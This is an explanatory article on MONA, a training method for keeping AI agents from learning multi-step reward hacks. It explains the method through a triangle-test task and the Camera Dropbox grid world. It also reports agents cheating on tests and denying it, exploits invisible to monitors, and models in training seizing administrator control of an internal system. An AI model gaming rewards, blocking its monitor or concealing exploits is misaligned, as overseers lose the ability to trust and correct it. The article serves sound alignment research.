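# Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) as a Training Method

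## Multi-step reward hacking and the terms needed to follow the method

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is a method for training AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. MONA is meant to keep agents from learning harmful plans that stretch over several steps, even when the overseer cannot tell that the plans are harmful. The overseer is whatever scores the agent's steps, and can be a person, another model or an automatic process. Myopic optimization trains each step only on its own score, ignoring the scores of later steps. Non-myopic approval restores the foresight this removes by including in each step's score the overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method in the paper *MONA* in January 2025 and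 presented it that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML 2025).

### Reinforcement learning in one small task

One task in the paper is simple enough to introduce the basic terms. The agent, a language model, receives a plain-English request to write a function that takes the three side lengths of a triangle and returns True if at least two are equal and False otherwise. The agent first writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the output that correct code should give, and then writes the code. An automatic grader scores the tests for validity and correctness, and the code by how many of the agent's own tests it passes.

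The *state* is the situation the agent faces at a given moment. At first this is the problem alone, and later it is the problem and the ten tests. An *action* is what the agent does in that state, here the whole text it writes in reply. The *policy* is the rule, stored in the model's weights, for choosing an action in each state, and training means changing this rule. A *reward* is the number assigned to an action.

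A *step* is one unit of output, which ends when a reward arrives or when the environment responds in a way that the agent can react to. Fifty lines of code written in one go are therefore one step. An *episode* is the whole sequence from the start of the task to its end, which is two steps in this case. Researchers sometimes use much smaller units. Zhang (2026) explains in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that the usual action in training for mathematical reasoning is a single token (a word or part of a word), while for agents that use tools or browse the web it is a complete turn. MONA usually uses the larger unit.

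The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. If the tests earn 0.9 and the code earns 0.6, the return is 1.5. A *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 written γ, can make later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the code's reward shrinks to 0.54 and the return to 1.44. In a longer task, γ² would multiply a reward two steps away, γ³ a reward three steps away, and so on. The *value function* gives the expected sum of future rewards from each state under the agent's policy. The state "problem plus these ten tests" has a high value if the agent usually passes such tests.

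The reward for the code arrives after the agent has finished the tests, which raises the problem of *credit assignment*, or deciding how much of a later reward should count toward an earlier action. Ordinary reinforcement learning (ordinary RL) trains each action on the return, which is the sum of the present and later rewards in the episode. Suppose a varied set of tests and an easy set both earn 0.9, and the agent's code then passes 60% of the varied tests but all of the easy ones. The return is 1.5 with the varied tests and 1.9 with the easy ones. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to write easy tests at the first step, even though the whole difference in return arises at the second.

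Credit assignment gets harder as episodes get longer. Zhang describes agent tasks of 10 to more than 100 turns with a single reward at the end. A training method that spreads this reward evenly gives a wrong tool call at turn 3 the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions that follow it. Zhang's survey covers 56 methods that assign credit more finely. Finer credit would not solve the problem with the triangle tests, though, because the easy tests did cause the higher return and a perfect method would credit them in full.

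### Reward hacking in one step and in several

The agent could make the tests easy by writing ten that all describe triangles with two equal sides. Every test is valid and correct, but the right answer is always True, so a useless one-line program that returns True for any input passes all ten.

This is *reward hacking*: an agent achieves a high reward in a way that the system's designer would not want if they understood it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) traces it to the gap between what designers want and the simpler measure they can put into a reward. The paper connects this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The forms it describes in language models include padded answers, flattery, invented reasoning and rewritten software tests. Seeing such a gap requires both the *observed reward*,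 which is what the training signal measures, and a *ground-truth score*, which separately measures what the designer wanted. For the triangle function, the observed reward comes from the agent's own tests, and a ground-truth score could come from tests that someone else wrote and the agent never sees.

Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking into two categories.

- **Single-step reward hacking:** the agent takes one undesired action and receives a high reward for it. A user asks a chatbot whether a business plan is sound, the chatbot praises a bad plan, and the pleased user gives the answer top marks.
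- **Multi-step reward hacking:** the agent follows an undesired strategy over several steps and achieves a high return, and at least two of the steps are jointly necessary for that return but insufficient alone. An office worker does much the same by arguing in January for a low sales target and collecting a bonus in December for beating it. The low target earns nothing by itself, and the same sales would have earned no bonus against an honest target.

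The triangle trick is a multi-step hack because it needs both the easy tests and the one-line program. Easy tests followed by an honest attempt at the function would only be a poor check of the code, and the one-line program would fail a varied set of tests. The same task also allows a single-step hack, in which the agent reads the tests at the second step and writes code that lists the expected answer to each, with no preparation at the first step. Whether a hack is single-step or multi-step depends on where the steps end. If the agent delivered tests and code together in one output, with one reward for both, the triangle trick would become a single-step hack, and MONA would not prevent it.

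### How common it is now

Reward hacking is common among current agents, although the rates vary widely. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a September report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) describes models that increasingly cheat on tests and use exploits that take more steps than earlier ones. Rogero found conflicting results across studies on whether more capable models hack more often.

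In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven frontier agents three data-modeling tasks with planted, optional shortcuts. On average, two AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a comparison over 25 scenarios that the safety company Gray Swan published in December 2026. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling such rates, because each depends on the task and on the software around the model.

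Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on chains of linked tasks. Two of the results are more directly relevant to MONA's concern with training and long tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developers trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, exploited loopholes in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining but different later training. Because the models differ in that whole later stage, the comparison suggests that reinforcement learning caused the higher rate but doesn't isolate its effect.

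Exploit rates also generally rose with the length of the chain. They were low for chains of one or two tasks and jumped at five. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth task being the first whose result the agent cannot check for itself, so length alone may explain less of the rise than it appears to.

### Why several steps are harder to judge

How often agents cheat is a separate question from how easily an overseer can detect it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a multi-step plan is harder to evaluate than a single action, for reasons that add to one another.

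The simplest is the number of possible plans. An agent with ten options at each step has 100,000 possible sequences of five actions. The overseer cannot think through all of them in advance, and training by trial and error may settle on one that nobody considered.

A long plan can also lead into situations that no person has met before. The standard example is the 37th move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo made in its second game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players, but after the game they recognized it as brilliant. Because the rules of Go define winning perfectly, a baffling move with a high score was still a good move. In an open-ended task, the reward itself may be wrong in unfamiliar territory. A strange plan with a high score may then be a discovery or a bad plan whose flaws the reward doesn't measure, and the overseer may be unable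 to tell which.

Early actions can also spoil the evaluation of later ones. The triangle tests are an example, since the agent writes them and then scores well on them. In another of the paper's tasks, the agent can push a block in front of the camera that monitors its work, which hides everything it does afterward. An agent with only one step has far less opportunity to do this.

These arguments rest on plausibility, and the paper does not measure how well people judge plans of different lengths. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that several steps are harder to evaluate than one step of similar length, but they concede that a very long single step is also very hard to evaluate.

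### Why noticing and correcting may not be enough

The usual remedy, which Farquhar and colleagues call patching, is to notice bad behavior and change the reward so that it no longer favors that behavior. In the triangle task, a developer could read some of the tests, see that every answer is True, and add a reward for variety. Patching works well when people can see the loophole. Thaman closed common loopholes by restricting which files the agents could read and checking their work more strictly. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in how often the agents completed the tasks. But Thaman counted only the exploits that the detection rules recognized, and describes the measured rates as lower bounds.

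Farquhar and colleagues consider patching reasonable for the systems of their time, and they list four assumptions behind it. The overseer must be able to tell that a course of action is bad. The developers must be able to design a fix that doesn't break the agent. They must also be able to switch the agent off and replace it. All this must happen before the agent does serious damage.

Everything else depends on the overseer noticing the reward hacking, and the recent record on detection is poor. Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. Reading a model's written reasoning helps only partly. Among the models in Thaman's benchmark that show their reasoning, 28% of the exploits had no explicit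 rationale for a monitor to find.

Rogero recounts a more serious case from OpenAI, in which models in training exploited an internal software management system for over two months, at first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. The company found out only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It revoked the access, patched the vulnerabilities and continued the training, but within days the models had found a new way to communicate through the same system.

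### Keeping the agent where the overseer can follow

*MONA*, a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah that accompanies the paper, compares the strategies people know how to evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight at night. Outside that area, people can only guess whether an action is good or bad. Research on scalable oversight tries to enlarge the lit area, for example by giving human raters better assistance. MONA leaves the lit area as it is and removes the incentive that training would otherwise give the agent to move beyond it.

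In the triangle task, this means that the agent's reward for writing the tests depends only on what the overseer thinks of them at that step. Passing them easily at the second step adds nothing to that reward. For the method to work here, the overseer only has to score the easy tests no higher than the varied ones. The overseer does not have to recognize ten triangles with equal sides as the start of a trick, or know that such a trick exists.

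MONA also removes the agent's incentive to learn good strategies that the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with MONA would have found AlphaGo's 37th move difficult, if not impossible, to learn.

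## How the training algorithm works

Both of MONA's changes to ordinary RL appear in the objective, the quantity that training is meant to maximize at each step.

### Three objectives

| Training | What training maximizes when the agent takes action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | r(s, a) + γ · E[v(s′)] |
| Myopic optimization alone | r(s, a) |
| MONA | rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a) |

Here r(s, a) is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, v is the value function and γ is the discount factor. E is an average over the possible next states, because the same action can lead to different ones. The formulas describe an ideal agent that always picks the action with the highest total, and real training only moves toward that ideal.

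In the triangle task, r(s, a) at the first step is the score for the tests, and v(s′) is the score the agent can expect for code written against those tests. In a longer task, v(s′) contains the next reward plus the value of the state after that, and so on to the end of the episode. A reward at step 50 can therefore change how training scores step 1. Training can find the link between the two steps by trial and error, even if no person understands it.

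Myopic optimization alone ignores all rewards after the current one, which is the same as setting γ to zero. The resulting agent can still behave coherently over many steps. Farquhar and colleagues compare it to a language model, which learns to predict one token at a time but can write coherent paragraphs. However, the training gives the agent no reason to prepare for later steps, whether the preparation is legitimate or part of a multi-step reward hack.

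MONA fills this gap with the approval, rᴬ(s, a), which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improved the agent's prospects. The other term, rᴵ(s, a), is the instantaneous reward, for which developers can use the environment's existing reward unchanged. The approval replaces the v(s′) of ordinary RL. Both describe the future, but ordinary RL learns v(s′) from the rewards that the agent went on to collect, including any it collected by cheating, while the approval comes from the overseer's judgment of the step. The overseer can combine the two terms in a single rating, as Farquhar and colleagues did in their experiments with language models.

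### From full episodes to one-step episodes

Most of the paper's experiments use a *policy-gradient* method, the usual way to train a neural network by reinforcement learning. The program subtracts a *baseline*, the expected score in that state, from the score of each action the agent takes to get the action's *advantage*. It then adjusts the network's weights to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

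Farquhar and colleagues leave this update as it is and edit the data that goes into it. Once the agent has finished its episodes, the program splits them into sub-episodes of one step each and adds the approval to each step's reward, unless the environment's reward already includes it. In outline:

```
repeat until training ends:

    # 1. Collect full episodes
    for each task in the batch:
        let the current policy act from the first step to the last
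        record the state s, action a and reward r of every step

    # 2. Split the episodes and add the approval
    for each recorded step:
        score = r + approval(s, a)
        save (s, a, score) as a complete episode of one step

    # 3. Run the usual policy-gradient update
    for each one-step episode:
        advantage = score - baseline(s)
        make a more likely in s if the advantage is positive
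        make a less likely in s if the advantage is negative
        move baseline(s) toward the score
```

For ordinary RL, the program would skip the second stage and score each step as its own reward plus the discounted rewards of all later steps.

An agent trained with MONA still goes through the whole task, and each step starts from the situation that its earlier steps produced. The agent can therefore react to a search result, fix an error it made three steps ago or carry out a twenty-step plan. Training also still improves every step, since the code step learns from the code's reward.

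The program updates the test-writing step using only that step's own score. The code's reward may still affect test-writing indirectly, because the same network produces both steps and an update meant for the code may also change how the model writes tests. This is an inference from the design, and any such change would be a side effect that training would not select for raising the code's reward.

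### A two-step example

The invented scores from the triangle task, along with invented approvals, show how the three objectives differ. Trivial and thorough tests both earn 0.9. The code then earns 1.0 after trivial tests and 0.6 after thorough ones, and later rewards count in full (γ = 1). At this point in training, the agent writes each kind of test half the time, so the baseline for the first step is the average of the two scores. An overseer who values coverage gives trivial tests an approval of 0.2 and thorough tests 0.4.

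| Training signal for the first step | Score of trivial tests | Score of thorough tests | Baseline | Advantage of trivial tests | Advantage of thorough tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9 | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 | 1.7 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Myopic optimization alone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| MONA | 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 | 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 | 1.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Ordinary RL with the same approval | 0.9 + 0.2 + 1.0 = 2.1 | 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.9 | 2.0 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

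Ordinary RL makes trivial tests more common. As they spread, the baseline rises toward 1.9, so a set of thorough tests, by then rare, has an advantage close to −0.4. Myopic optimization alone favors neither kind of test, so the agent keeps its initial habits, apart from random drift. MONA makes thorough tests more common.

In the last row, the agent gets the same approval but the later reward still flows back, and training again favors trivial tests. The overseer's preference for coverage contributes 0.2, less than the 0.4 from the easier second step. The overseer could reverse this by raising the difference in approval above 0.4, but would have to know how much reward the trick gains, and therefore know about the trick. Under MONA, a difference of 0.2 is enough, and so is a smaller one if it stands out from the random variation in the ratings.

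The second step works the same way in all four cases. If the tests happen to be trivial, a one-line program passes them and earns the full 1.0. MONA reinforces that program, as any other kind of training would, but it doesn't reinforce the tests that let the program pass.

### Credit among the tokens of one step

In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the model writes up to 4,096 tokens in each step, with one step for the tests and one for the code. Each step gets a single score. MONA uses the standard reinforcement learning algorithm to determine how the score for the tests affects each token in them. If the model begins its answer by listing unusual triangles and writes better tests because of the list, the list gets credit too.

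Researchers assign advantages to the tokens in a response in more than one way. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) treat the whole response as a single action, so all of its tokens share one advantage. They use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far a single update can change the agent's behavior. *VETTA* (2026) describes a method that combines an advantage for the complete response with a second one that distinguishes between the choices made within it. Either approach would be compatible with MONA if every advantage it uses includes only the current step's score, but this is a deduction, since neither method has that restriction as published.

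A developer cannot implement MONA just by setting γ = 0 in a typical training program. Much of this software treats each token as a separate action, applies the discount between tokens, and gives the reward at the last token of the response. With γ = 0, only that last token would get credit for the reward. MONA sets γ = 0 between steps, but γ can stay at or near 1 between the tokens within a step.

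Single-step reward hacking can still occur because training assigns full credit among the tokens within a step. Within those 4,096 tokens, training pushes the agent to find whatever raises the score, as strongly as ordinary RL does.

### What must change in language-model training code

Most current programs for training agents pass later rewards back to earlier steps to get good credit assignment. Recent work on turn-level reinforcement learning shows how they do this; a "turn" in that work is usually what MONA calls a step. The changes that MONA would need are deduced from the published formulas.

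**Value estimates.** PPO programs usually compute advantages with a formula known as generalized advantage estimation. As Li and colleagues give it, the calculation starts from an error term for each action:

δ = r + γ · v(next state) − v(current state)

The advantage of an action is its own δ plus γλ times the advantage of the next action. The setting λ, which is between 0 and 1, controls how much the calculation relies on the rewards that actually came later rather than on estimates of them. If a task gives a reward only at the end, the δ of an intermediate turn is the discounted value of the next state minus the value of the current one, so the turn earns credit only for leading to a more promising state.

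In the invented example, the value of the starting state is 1.7 and the value of the state after trivial tests is 1.0. The δ for trivial tests is therefore 0.9 + 1.0 − 1.7 = +0.2, which is the entire incentive to write them. Setting λ to zero does not make the agent short-sighted. It does not change this δ, because the later reward enters through the value estimate. For MONA, the program has to treat the end of every step as the end of an episode, which sets the value of the next state to zero and stops the sum over later advantages.

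The network that produces the value estimates, called the *critic*, must also change. Li and colleagues train theirs to predict the discounted return from the current turn to the end of the episode, but under MONA it should predict only the current step's score. In a program that works token by token, a critic left over from ordinary RL could subtly let expected later rewards influence training on the current step. Its estimate would rise partway through a list of tests, as soon as the tests began to look easy, and with λ below 1 the tokens responsible would get credit for the rise.

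Turn-level critics can still give an action credit for later rewards. For example, AgentPRM, a method in Zhang's survey, trains a critic for whole steps, and its update rule adds the discounted value of the next state to the current state's reward.

**Advantages shared across an episode.** Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a popular method that needs no critic. The program runs the same task several times and compares the results. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation. The program subtracts the group's average return from the episode's return, divides by the standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token in the episode as its advantage. Suppose that, in the example, two of four episodes have trivial tests and return 1.9 each, while the other two have thorough tests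 and return 1.5 each. The average is 1.7 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so every token of the trivial tests gets an advantage of +1, as if the tests themselves had been excellent.

To keep later rewards from affecting earlier steps here, the program would have to compare the scores of single steps that started from the same state. This is easy at the first step, where every episode starts from the same problem, but by the second step each episode has its own tests and so starts from a different state. MT-GRPO, a variant by Wei and colleagues, handles this by sampling a group of responses from the same state at every turn. Its formula then adds the advantages of later turns, multiplied by a coefficient α for each turn of distance. Setting α to zero would remove those later advantages and leave something close to MONA.

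The number of episodes MT-GRPO must sample grows exponentially with the number of turns. With G responses at each turn and K turns, it needs G^(K − 1) episodes for one task. Eight responses per turn over five turns require 4,096 episodes, so a learned baseline looks more practical for long tasks.

Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies random differences in the ratings when the overseer has no real preference. Suppose two equally good sets of tests get ratings of 0.89 and 0.91 by chance. After the division, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if one set were really better. A developer who combined MONA with GRPO would probably want to leave out the division or average several ratings of each output.

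Training is still non-myopic if it splits episodes into steps but credits every step based on the final reward. *RL Algorithms for Agents*, from the documentation of the agent-training library rLLM, describes two ways to train language-model agents whose steps are stored as separate prompts and responses. By default, rLLM computes an advantage for the last step from the final reward and copies it to all earlier steps. It can instead give each step its own reward. With the default, the data look like the one-step episodes in the pseudocode, but the step that wrote the trivial tests is still credited based on the score of the code that followed.

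The option with separate rewards could serve as a starting point for MONA. rLLM also accepts precomputed advantages, one per step, and applies each to all the tokens in that step's response. A developer could subtract a baseline from the MONA score and pass in the result without changing the rest of the program.

The published method closest to MONA's split is probably turn-decomposed PPO, which Wei and colleagues used as a comparison method. It cuts each episode into single turns and trains on each turn as an independent example. They tested it on an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia in up to four turns. A judge model scored the intermediate turns for correct formatting and useful search results, with a deduction for each search. Across seven sets of questions, the agent's answers matched the correct ones 29.3% of the time on average, compared with 44.7% when the same kind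 of rewards were used with PPO over full episodes. Agents trained on single turns often scored high on the intermediate turns and then failed at the final answer, which Wei and colleagues interpreted as a sign that training had over-optimized the per-turn scores.

This drop suggests that removing later rewards can hurt accuracy when the step scores contain little foresight. The judge's criteria mostly covered what a turn had found, and barely covered how well it prepared for the next one. But the missing later rewards may not explain the whole drop. Accuracy also fell, from 43.2% to 33.5%, when the split version took its rewards from the final answer instead of the judge. The split versions also ran on a different code base, so differences in the code may have contributed.

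### The tabular version and Camera Dropbox

In a very small environment, a program can list every state and store a number for each one, with no neural network. The standard algorithm for this is *value iteration*. Farquhar and colleagues start with a table in which every state has a value of zero and repeat this update:

V(s) ← the maximum over actions a of E[r(s, a) + V(s′)]

After one update, each entry is the best reward available in a single step. After two updates, it is the best total available in two steps, because the values of the neighboring states already include their own best rewards. Each further update adds one step, so the number of updates, M, is the optimization horizon. After the last update, the agent picks the action with the highest total in each state.

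For MONA, the program adds the approval to the reward and sets M = 1. When M equals the full episode length, the algorithm is standard value iteration, the tabular form of ordinary RL. Intermediate values of M allow a gradual comparison between the two methods.

Farquhar and colleagues used this version in Camera Dropbox, a toy environment adapted from a 2015 model by Stuart Armstrong. The agent moves around a four-by-four grid that contains two boxes. It is supposed to push one of them into a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera just outside the grid, at the other end of the bottom row, points toward the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. But a box on the bottom row can block the camera's view, so the agent can push one box in undetected and then go on to the other.

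The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box that goes into the hole and loses 0.01 with every step. Each episode lasts at most 50 steps and begins from a random arrangement in which neither box touches the edge and both can reach the hole. The ground-truth score, which the agent never receives, is 1 for the first box and −1 for each further box.

The hack earns more observed reward than the intended behavior. An agent that does what the designers want earns at most 1, minus a penalty for its steps. An agent that blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes earns 2, minus the same kind of penalty, so it finishes with 1.5 even if it uses all 50 steps. The two boxes cancel out in the ground-truth score. The hack takes several steps in combination, because moving a box into the camera's line of sight earns nothing by itself.

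A myopic agent without approval would be lost here. Every move costs 0.01 except the push that drops a box into the hole, so from most positions all moves look equally good. To construct an approval, Farquhar and colleagues first used value iteration to find the best policy for the ground-truth score. They then calculated how much that policy could still earn from each position, and this number became the approval for any move that leads there. (They also tried approval with added noise, and no approval at all.)

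This approval can guide an agent that looks only one step ahead. Suppose the agent can push in the first box in six moves. A good move leaves five more, so the new position is worth 1 − 5 × 0.01 = 0.95. A wrong turn that leaves seven is worth 0.93. After the 0.01 penalty for the move itself, the scores are 0.94 and 0.92, so the agent takes the good move without knowing anything about the hole. Leaving one box in front of the camera to fetch the other scores lower because it is a detour under this approval. The second box never adds to the score, because the policy behind the approval would not push it in.

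In the experiments, the agent with M = 1 did not learn the hack, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera.

### The comparison with PPO

Farquhar and colleagues repeated the Camera Dropbox comparison with a neural network and a standard PPO program, splitting the episodes as in the pseudocode. They trained ten agents with each method. The agents trained with ordinary PPO learned to block the camera, while those trained with PPO and MONA learned to push in a single box.

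The paper shows this result as curves, and Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final figures from the data that the DeepMind team had released:

| Final behavior | Ordinary RL | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Intended behavior | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Failure at the task | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Heath did not retrain these agents at full scale, which would have taken about a million PPO steps per run. The figures therefore confirm the original team's recorded results but are not an independent replication.

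Heath also lists a discount factor of 1.0 among the published program's settings. Later rewards would count in full if the program could reach them, so the short-sightedness comes entirely from how it splits up the episodes. It is therefore important that the split is correct. Heath's own version collects episodes from four copies of the environment at once and includes a test that every reward stays attached to the right step after the program rearranges the data.

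The zero in the table could have another explanation. Approval steers the agent toward honest moves from the beginning, so the agent may rarely encounter the hack and have little chance to learn it. If that is why MONA works, it might fail with an agent that had already found the hack. To check this, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the hack and switched to the intended behavior in about as many training steps as an agent starting from scratch. They ran only three trials and plotted the one with the highest observed reward, but report that the other two looked similar.

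Both PPO experiments used the ideal approval, without noise. Computing it required the ground-truth score and a policy that already solved the task in the intended way. The 99.9% result is therefore evidence that the algorithm can follow a perfect overseer in a small world, but it doesn't show how well the method works with an overseer who has to guess.

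## What the approval measures and how accurate it must be

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much a step improves the agent's prospects. It determines how far an agent trained with MONA learns to prepare for later steps.

### An estimate of later rewards

In their theoretical results, Farquhar and colleagues write the approval as

rᴬ(s, a) = E[v_π(s′)]

where v_π(s′) is the sum of rewards that some policy π would go on to collect from the next state. The policy π can be the best possible one, for example, or the policy of a human expert. Real overseers rarely calculate anything like this. A person who gives a set of tests 7 out of 10 for usefulness is making a rough guess at the same kind of quantity.

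The formula describes how good the next state is, while "improvement" suggests a comparison with the state before it. The difference doesn't affect training, because the earlier state's value is the same whichever action the agent takes, and subtracting the baseline removes it. In the triangle task, approvals of 5.2 for trivial tests and 5.4 for thorough ones would train the agent just as approvals of 0.2 and 0.4 would.

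The size of the differences in approval between actions matters, because training adds the approval to the instantaneous reward. An overseer can rank every action correctly and still mislead the agent by rating the actions too close together. If a careless action earns 0.3 more instantaneous reward than a careful one, an approval that favors the careful action by 0.1 will not change the agent's choice.

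### Reward shaping

Farquhar and colleagues describe approval as a kind of *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards to guide an agent's learning. Shaping can go badly wrong, as in a 1998 experiment that Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Researchers teaching an agent to ride a bicycle rewarded it for riding toward a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles around its starting point.

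Klassen gives a simplified version with numbers. Each move gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move in the right direction. A move forward then gives a total of 2 and a move back gives -1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. If it can do this forever, it has no reason to finish.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found the standard remedy in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and sets the bonus for moving from s to s′ to γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s). In the bicycle example, a move forward now adds 3 and a move back subtracts 3, so the bonuses cancel out over any loop. Ng and colleagues proved that bonuses of this form never change which policies are optimal. The most helpful potential is the optimal value function, because the reward for each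 move then immediately reflects its long-term worth.

This guarantee would be a drawback for MONA, because if the best policy under the original reward is a hack, it is still the best policy after potential-based shaping. In Camera Dropbox, the grid world with two boxes and a camera, an ordinary RL agent trained with shaping would still do best by blocking the camera. MONA's approval can change which policy is best because it replaces the later rewards.

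Replacing the later rewards also solves the bicycle problem without potentials. Turning back scores −1 while going forward scores 2, and the bonus for going forward again later does not count toward the decision to turn back. A myopic agent with the faulty bonus would therefore ride straight to the goal.

The published method closest to MONA in form comes from Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. They add a guess h about the value of the next state to each reward, and shorten the agent's horizon to match:

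new reward = r(s, a) + (1 − λ) · γ · E[h(s′)]

new discount factor = λ · γ

With λ = 1, this is ordinary RL. With λ = 0, it has the same form as MONA's objective, and the guess serves as the approval. Cheng and colleagues raise λ during training until the agent optimizes the full return, because their goal is to speed up learning. A MONA developer would leave λ at 0, because raising it to 1 would bring back the incentive for multi-step reward hacking.

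### Foresight that someone had to have

In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two ways in which training can make an agent take the future into account. In *foresight via optimization*, later rewards reinforce the early steps that led to them, even if nobody knows why those steps helped. In *foresight via reward*, the person who sets the reward thinks about the future and gives higher rewards to actions that look useful for it.

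Suppose an agent that manages purchases sends a supplier an odd message at step 3 and gets a large discount at step 40. Ordinary RL reinforces the message whether it was a clever offer or a veiled threat. Under MONA, the message earns approval only if the overseer has reason to expect it to help. Even if the agent understood that a strange message would bring a discount, training would give it no extra reward for sending one that the overseer didn't expect to help.

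The agent is limited to steps that the overseer can recognize as useful at the time, but it can still do things the overseer would not have done. People can often recognize a good plan that they could not have come up with, and an agent can carry out a familiar strategy at a speed and scale that no person could match.

### Where the approval can come from

Farquhar and colleagues allow approval to come from many sources, as long as it does not depend on what actually happened after the step. The agent needs approval only during training, so the overseer can be slow. Their blog post mentions spending thousands of human hours researching an action's possible consequences. The sources differ mainly in cost and in the kinds of errors they produce.

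A hand-written rule takes the fewest resources to run and is the easiest to inspect. Cheng and colleagues used one that subtracted 100 times the remaining distance to guide a simulated robot arm whose reward depended only on whether it had reached its target. The arm learned quickly, while a standard algorithm struggled with both the plain reward and potential-based shaping. The rule worked because distance is a good measure of progress for a reaching arm. Research plans and software tests have no such measure, and a crude substitute like the number of tests would leave out most of what matters.

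Human raters can provide the approval, either by scoring each step or by choosing the better of two. Farquhar and colleagues cite earlier research showing that human feedback often already contains foresight. The main drawback is the number of judgments required. If an agent completes 1,000 tasks of 50 steps each, the raters have to score 50,000 steps, compared with 1,000 results if they graded only the finished work. Choosing between two steps may be easier than scoring them, but the developer must then convert the choices into numbers on the same scale as the instantaneous reward.

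A reward model, a network trained to predict human ratings, can reduce this cost. Once raters have scored a sample of steps, the model can score the rest cheaply. However, the model will overrate some outputs, and training pushes the agent to find them. Heath points out that learned approval is the same kind of imperfect proxy that makes MONA necessary.

An AI judge can follow written principles instead of imitating ratings. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a variant of constitutional AI, in which a language model gives feedback based on such principles. For MONA, the principles could describe the habits of sound reasoning and practical work that usually make a step useful. This saves human labor but requires running the judge on every step. A judge built from the same model as the agent may also overlook the same problems as the agent.

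Debate between models takes more compute. A commenter on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues imagined training a computer-using agent on a trillion small actions of about ten tokens each. For each action, one model would argue in favor, another against, and a judge would decide, using 10,000 tokens in total. The debates would take 1,000 times as many tokens as the agent's own actions. In reply, someone suggested combining about 100 such actions into one step. If the debates stayed the same length, they would then take 10 times as many tokens as the actions, but the agent would have more room for single-step reward hacking.

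Another commenter, who had worked on the project, described how such a debate could keep a person involved. The rater sees a problem, the agent's reasoning so far and two possible next steps. Two models argue over which step is better, for example by pointing out that an impressive-looking step only rephrases something the agent wrote 50,000 tokens earlier. The rater scores a leap they cannot follow, even a correct one, lower than a series of smaller steps that make sense. The judge model learns to imitate the rater, and its scores train the approval model. No experiments have tested this proposal, which assumes that the agent cannot easily fool the rater and the debaters together.

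According to the first reply, debate is unnecessary for weak agents, and an ordinary human overseer, or perhaps a language model, should be enough. Its example is an agent booking a table at a restaurant. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu", but at the next step the overseer can see the mistake, approve going back, and then approve a click on "Book". The agent would be somewhat inefficient but not useless.

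Whatever the source of the approval, it is often combined with the instantaneous reward in a single score. A programmer who rates a set of tests may consider both whether the tests are correct and whether they will help with the code, without separating the two. The developer cannot easily check how much weight the future has in such a combined rating.

### Letting the agent explain its step

The agent can also explain why a step is a good idea before the overseer scores it. This can make the approval more accurate and lets the agent earn credit for good ideas the overseer would not have understood alone. In the triangle task, the agent might point out that one of its tests covers three lengths that cannot form a triangle.

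The agent's explanation is part of the step being rated, though, so training rewards whatever makes it persuasive. An agent could describe ten triangles with equal sides as "a broad range of sizes" and get a higher rating from a hurried reader. Farquhar and colleagues accept that explanations can make single-step reward hacking more likely, although MONA still removes the incentive to prepare hacks for later steps.

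### Two theorems about good approval

Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about how well an agent can do under MONA if the approval is exactly right.

**If the approval equals the value of the next state under an optimal policy, MONA produces an optimal policy.** MONA's score for an action is then the reward for that step plus the optimal value of the next state, which is the highest return available after that action. An agent that picks the highest-scoring action in every state therefore follows an optimal policy.

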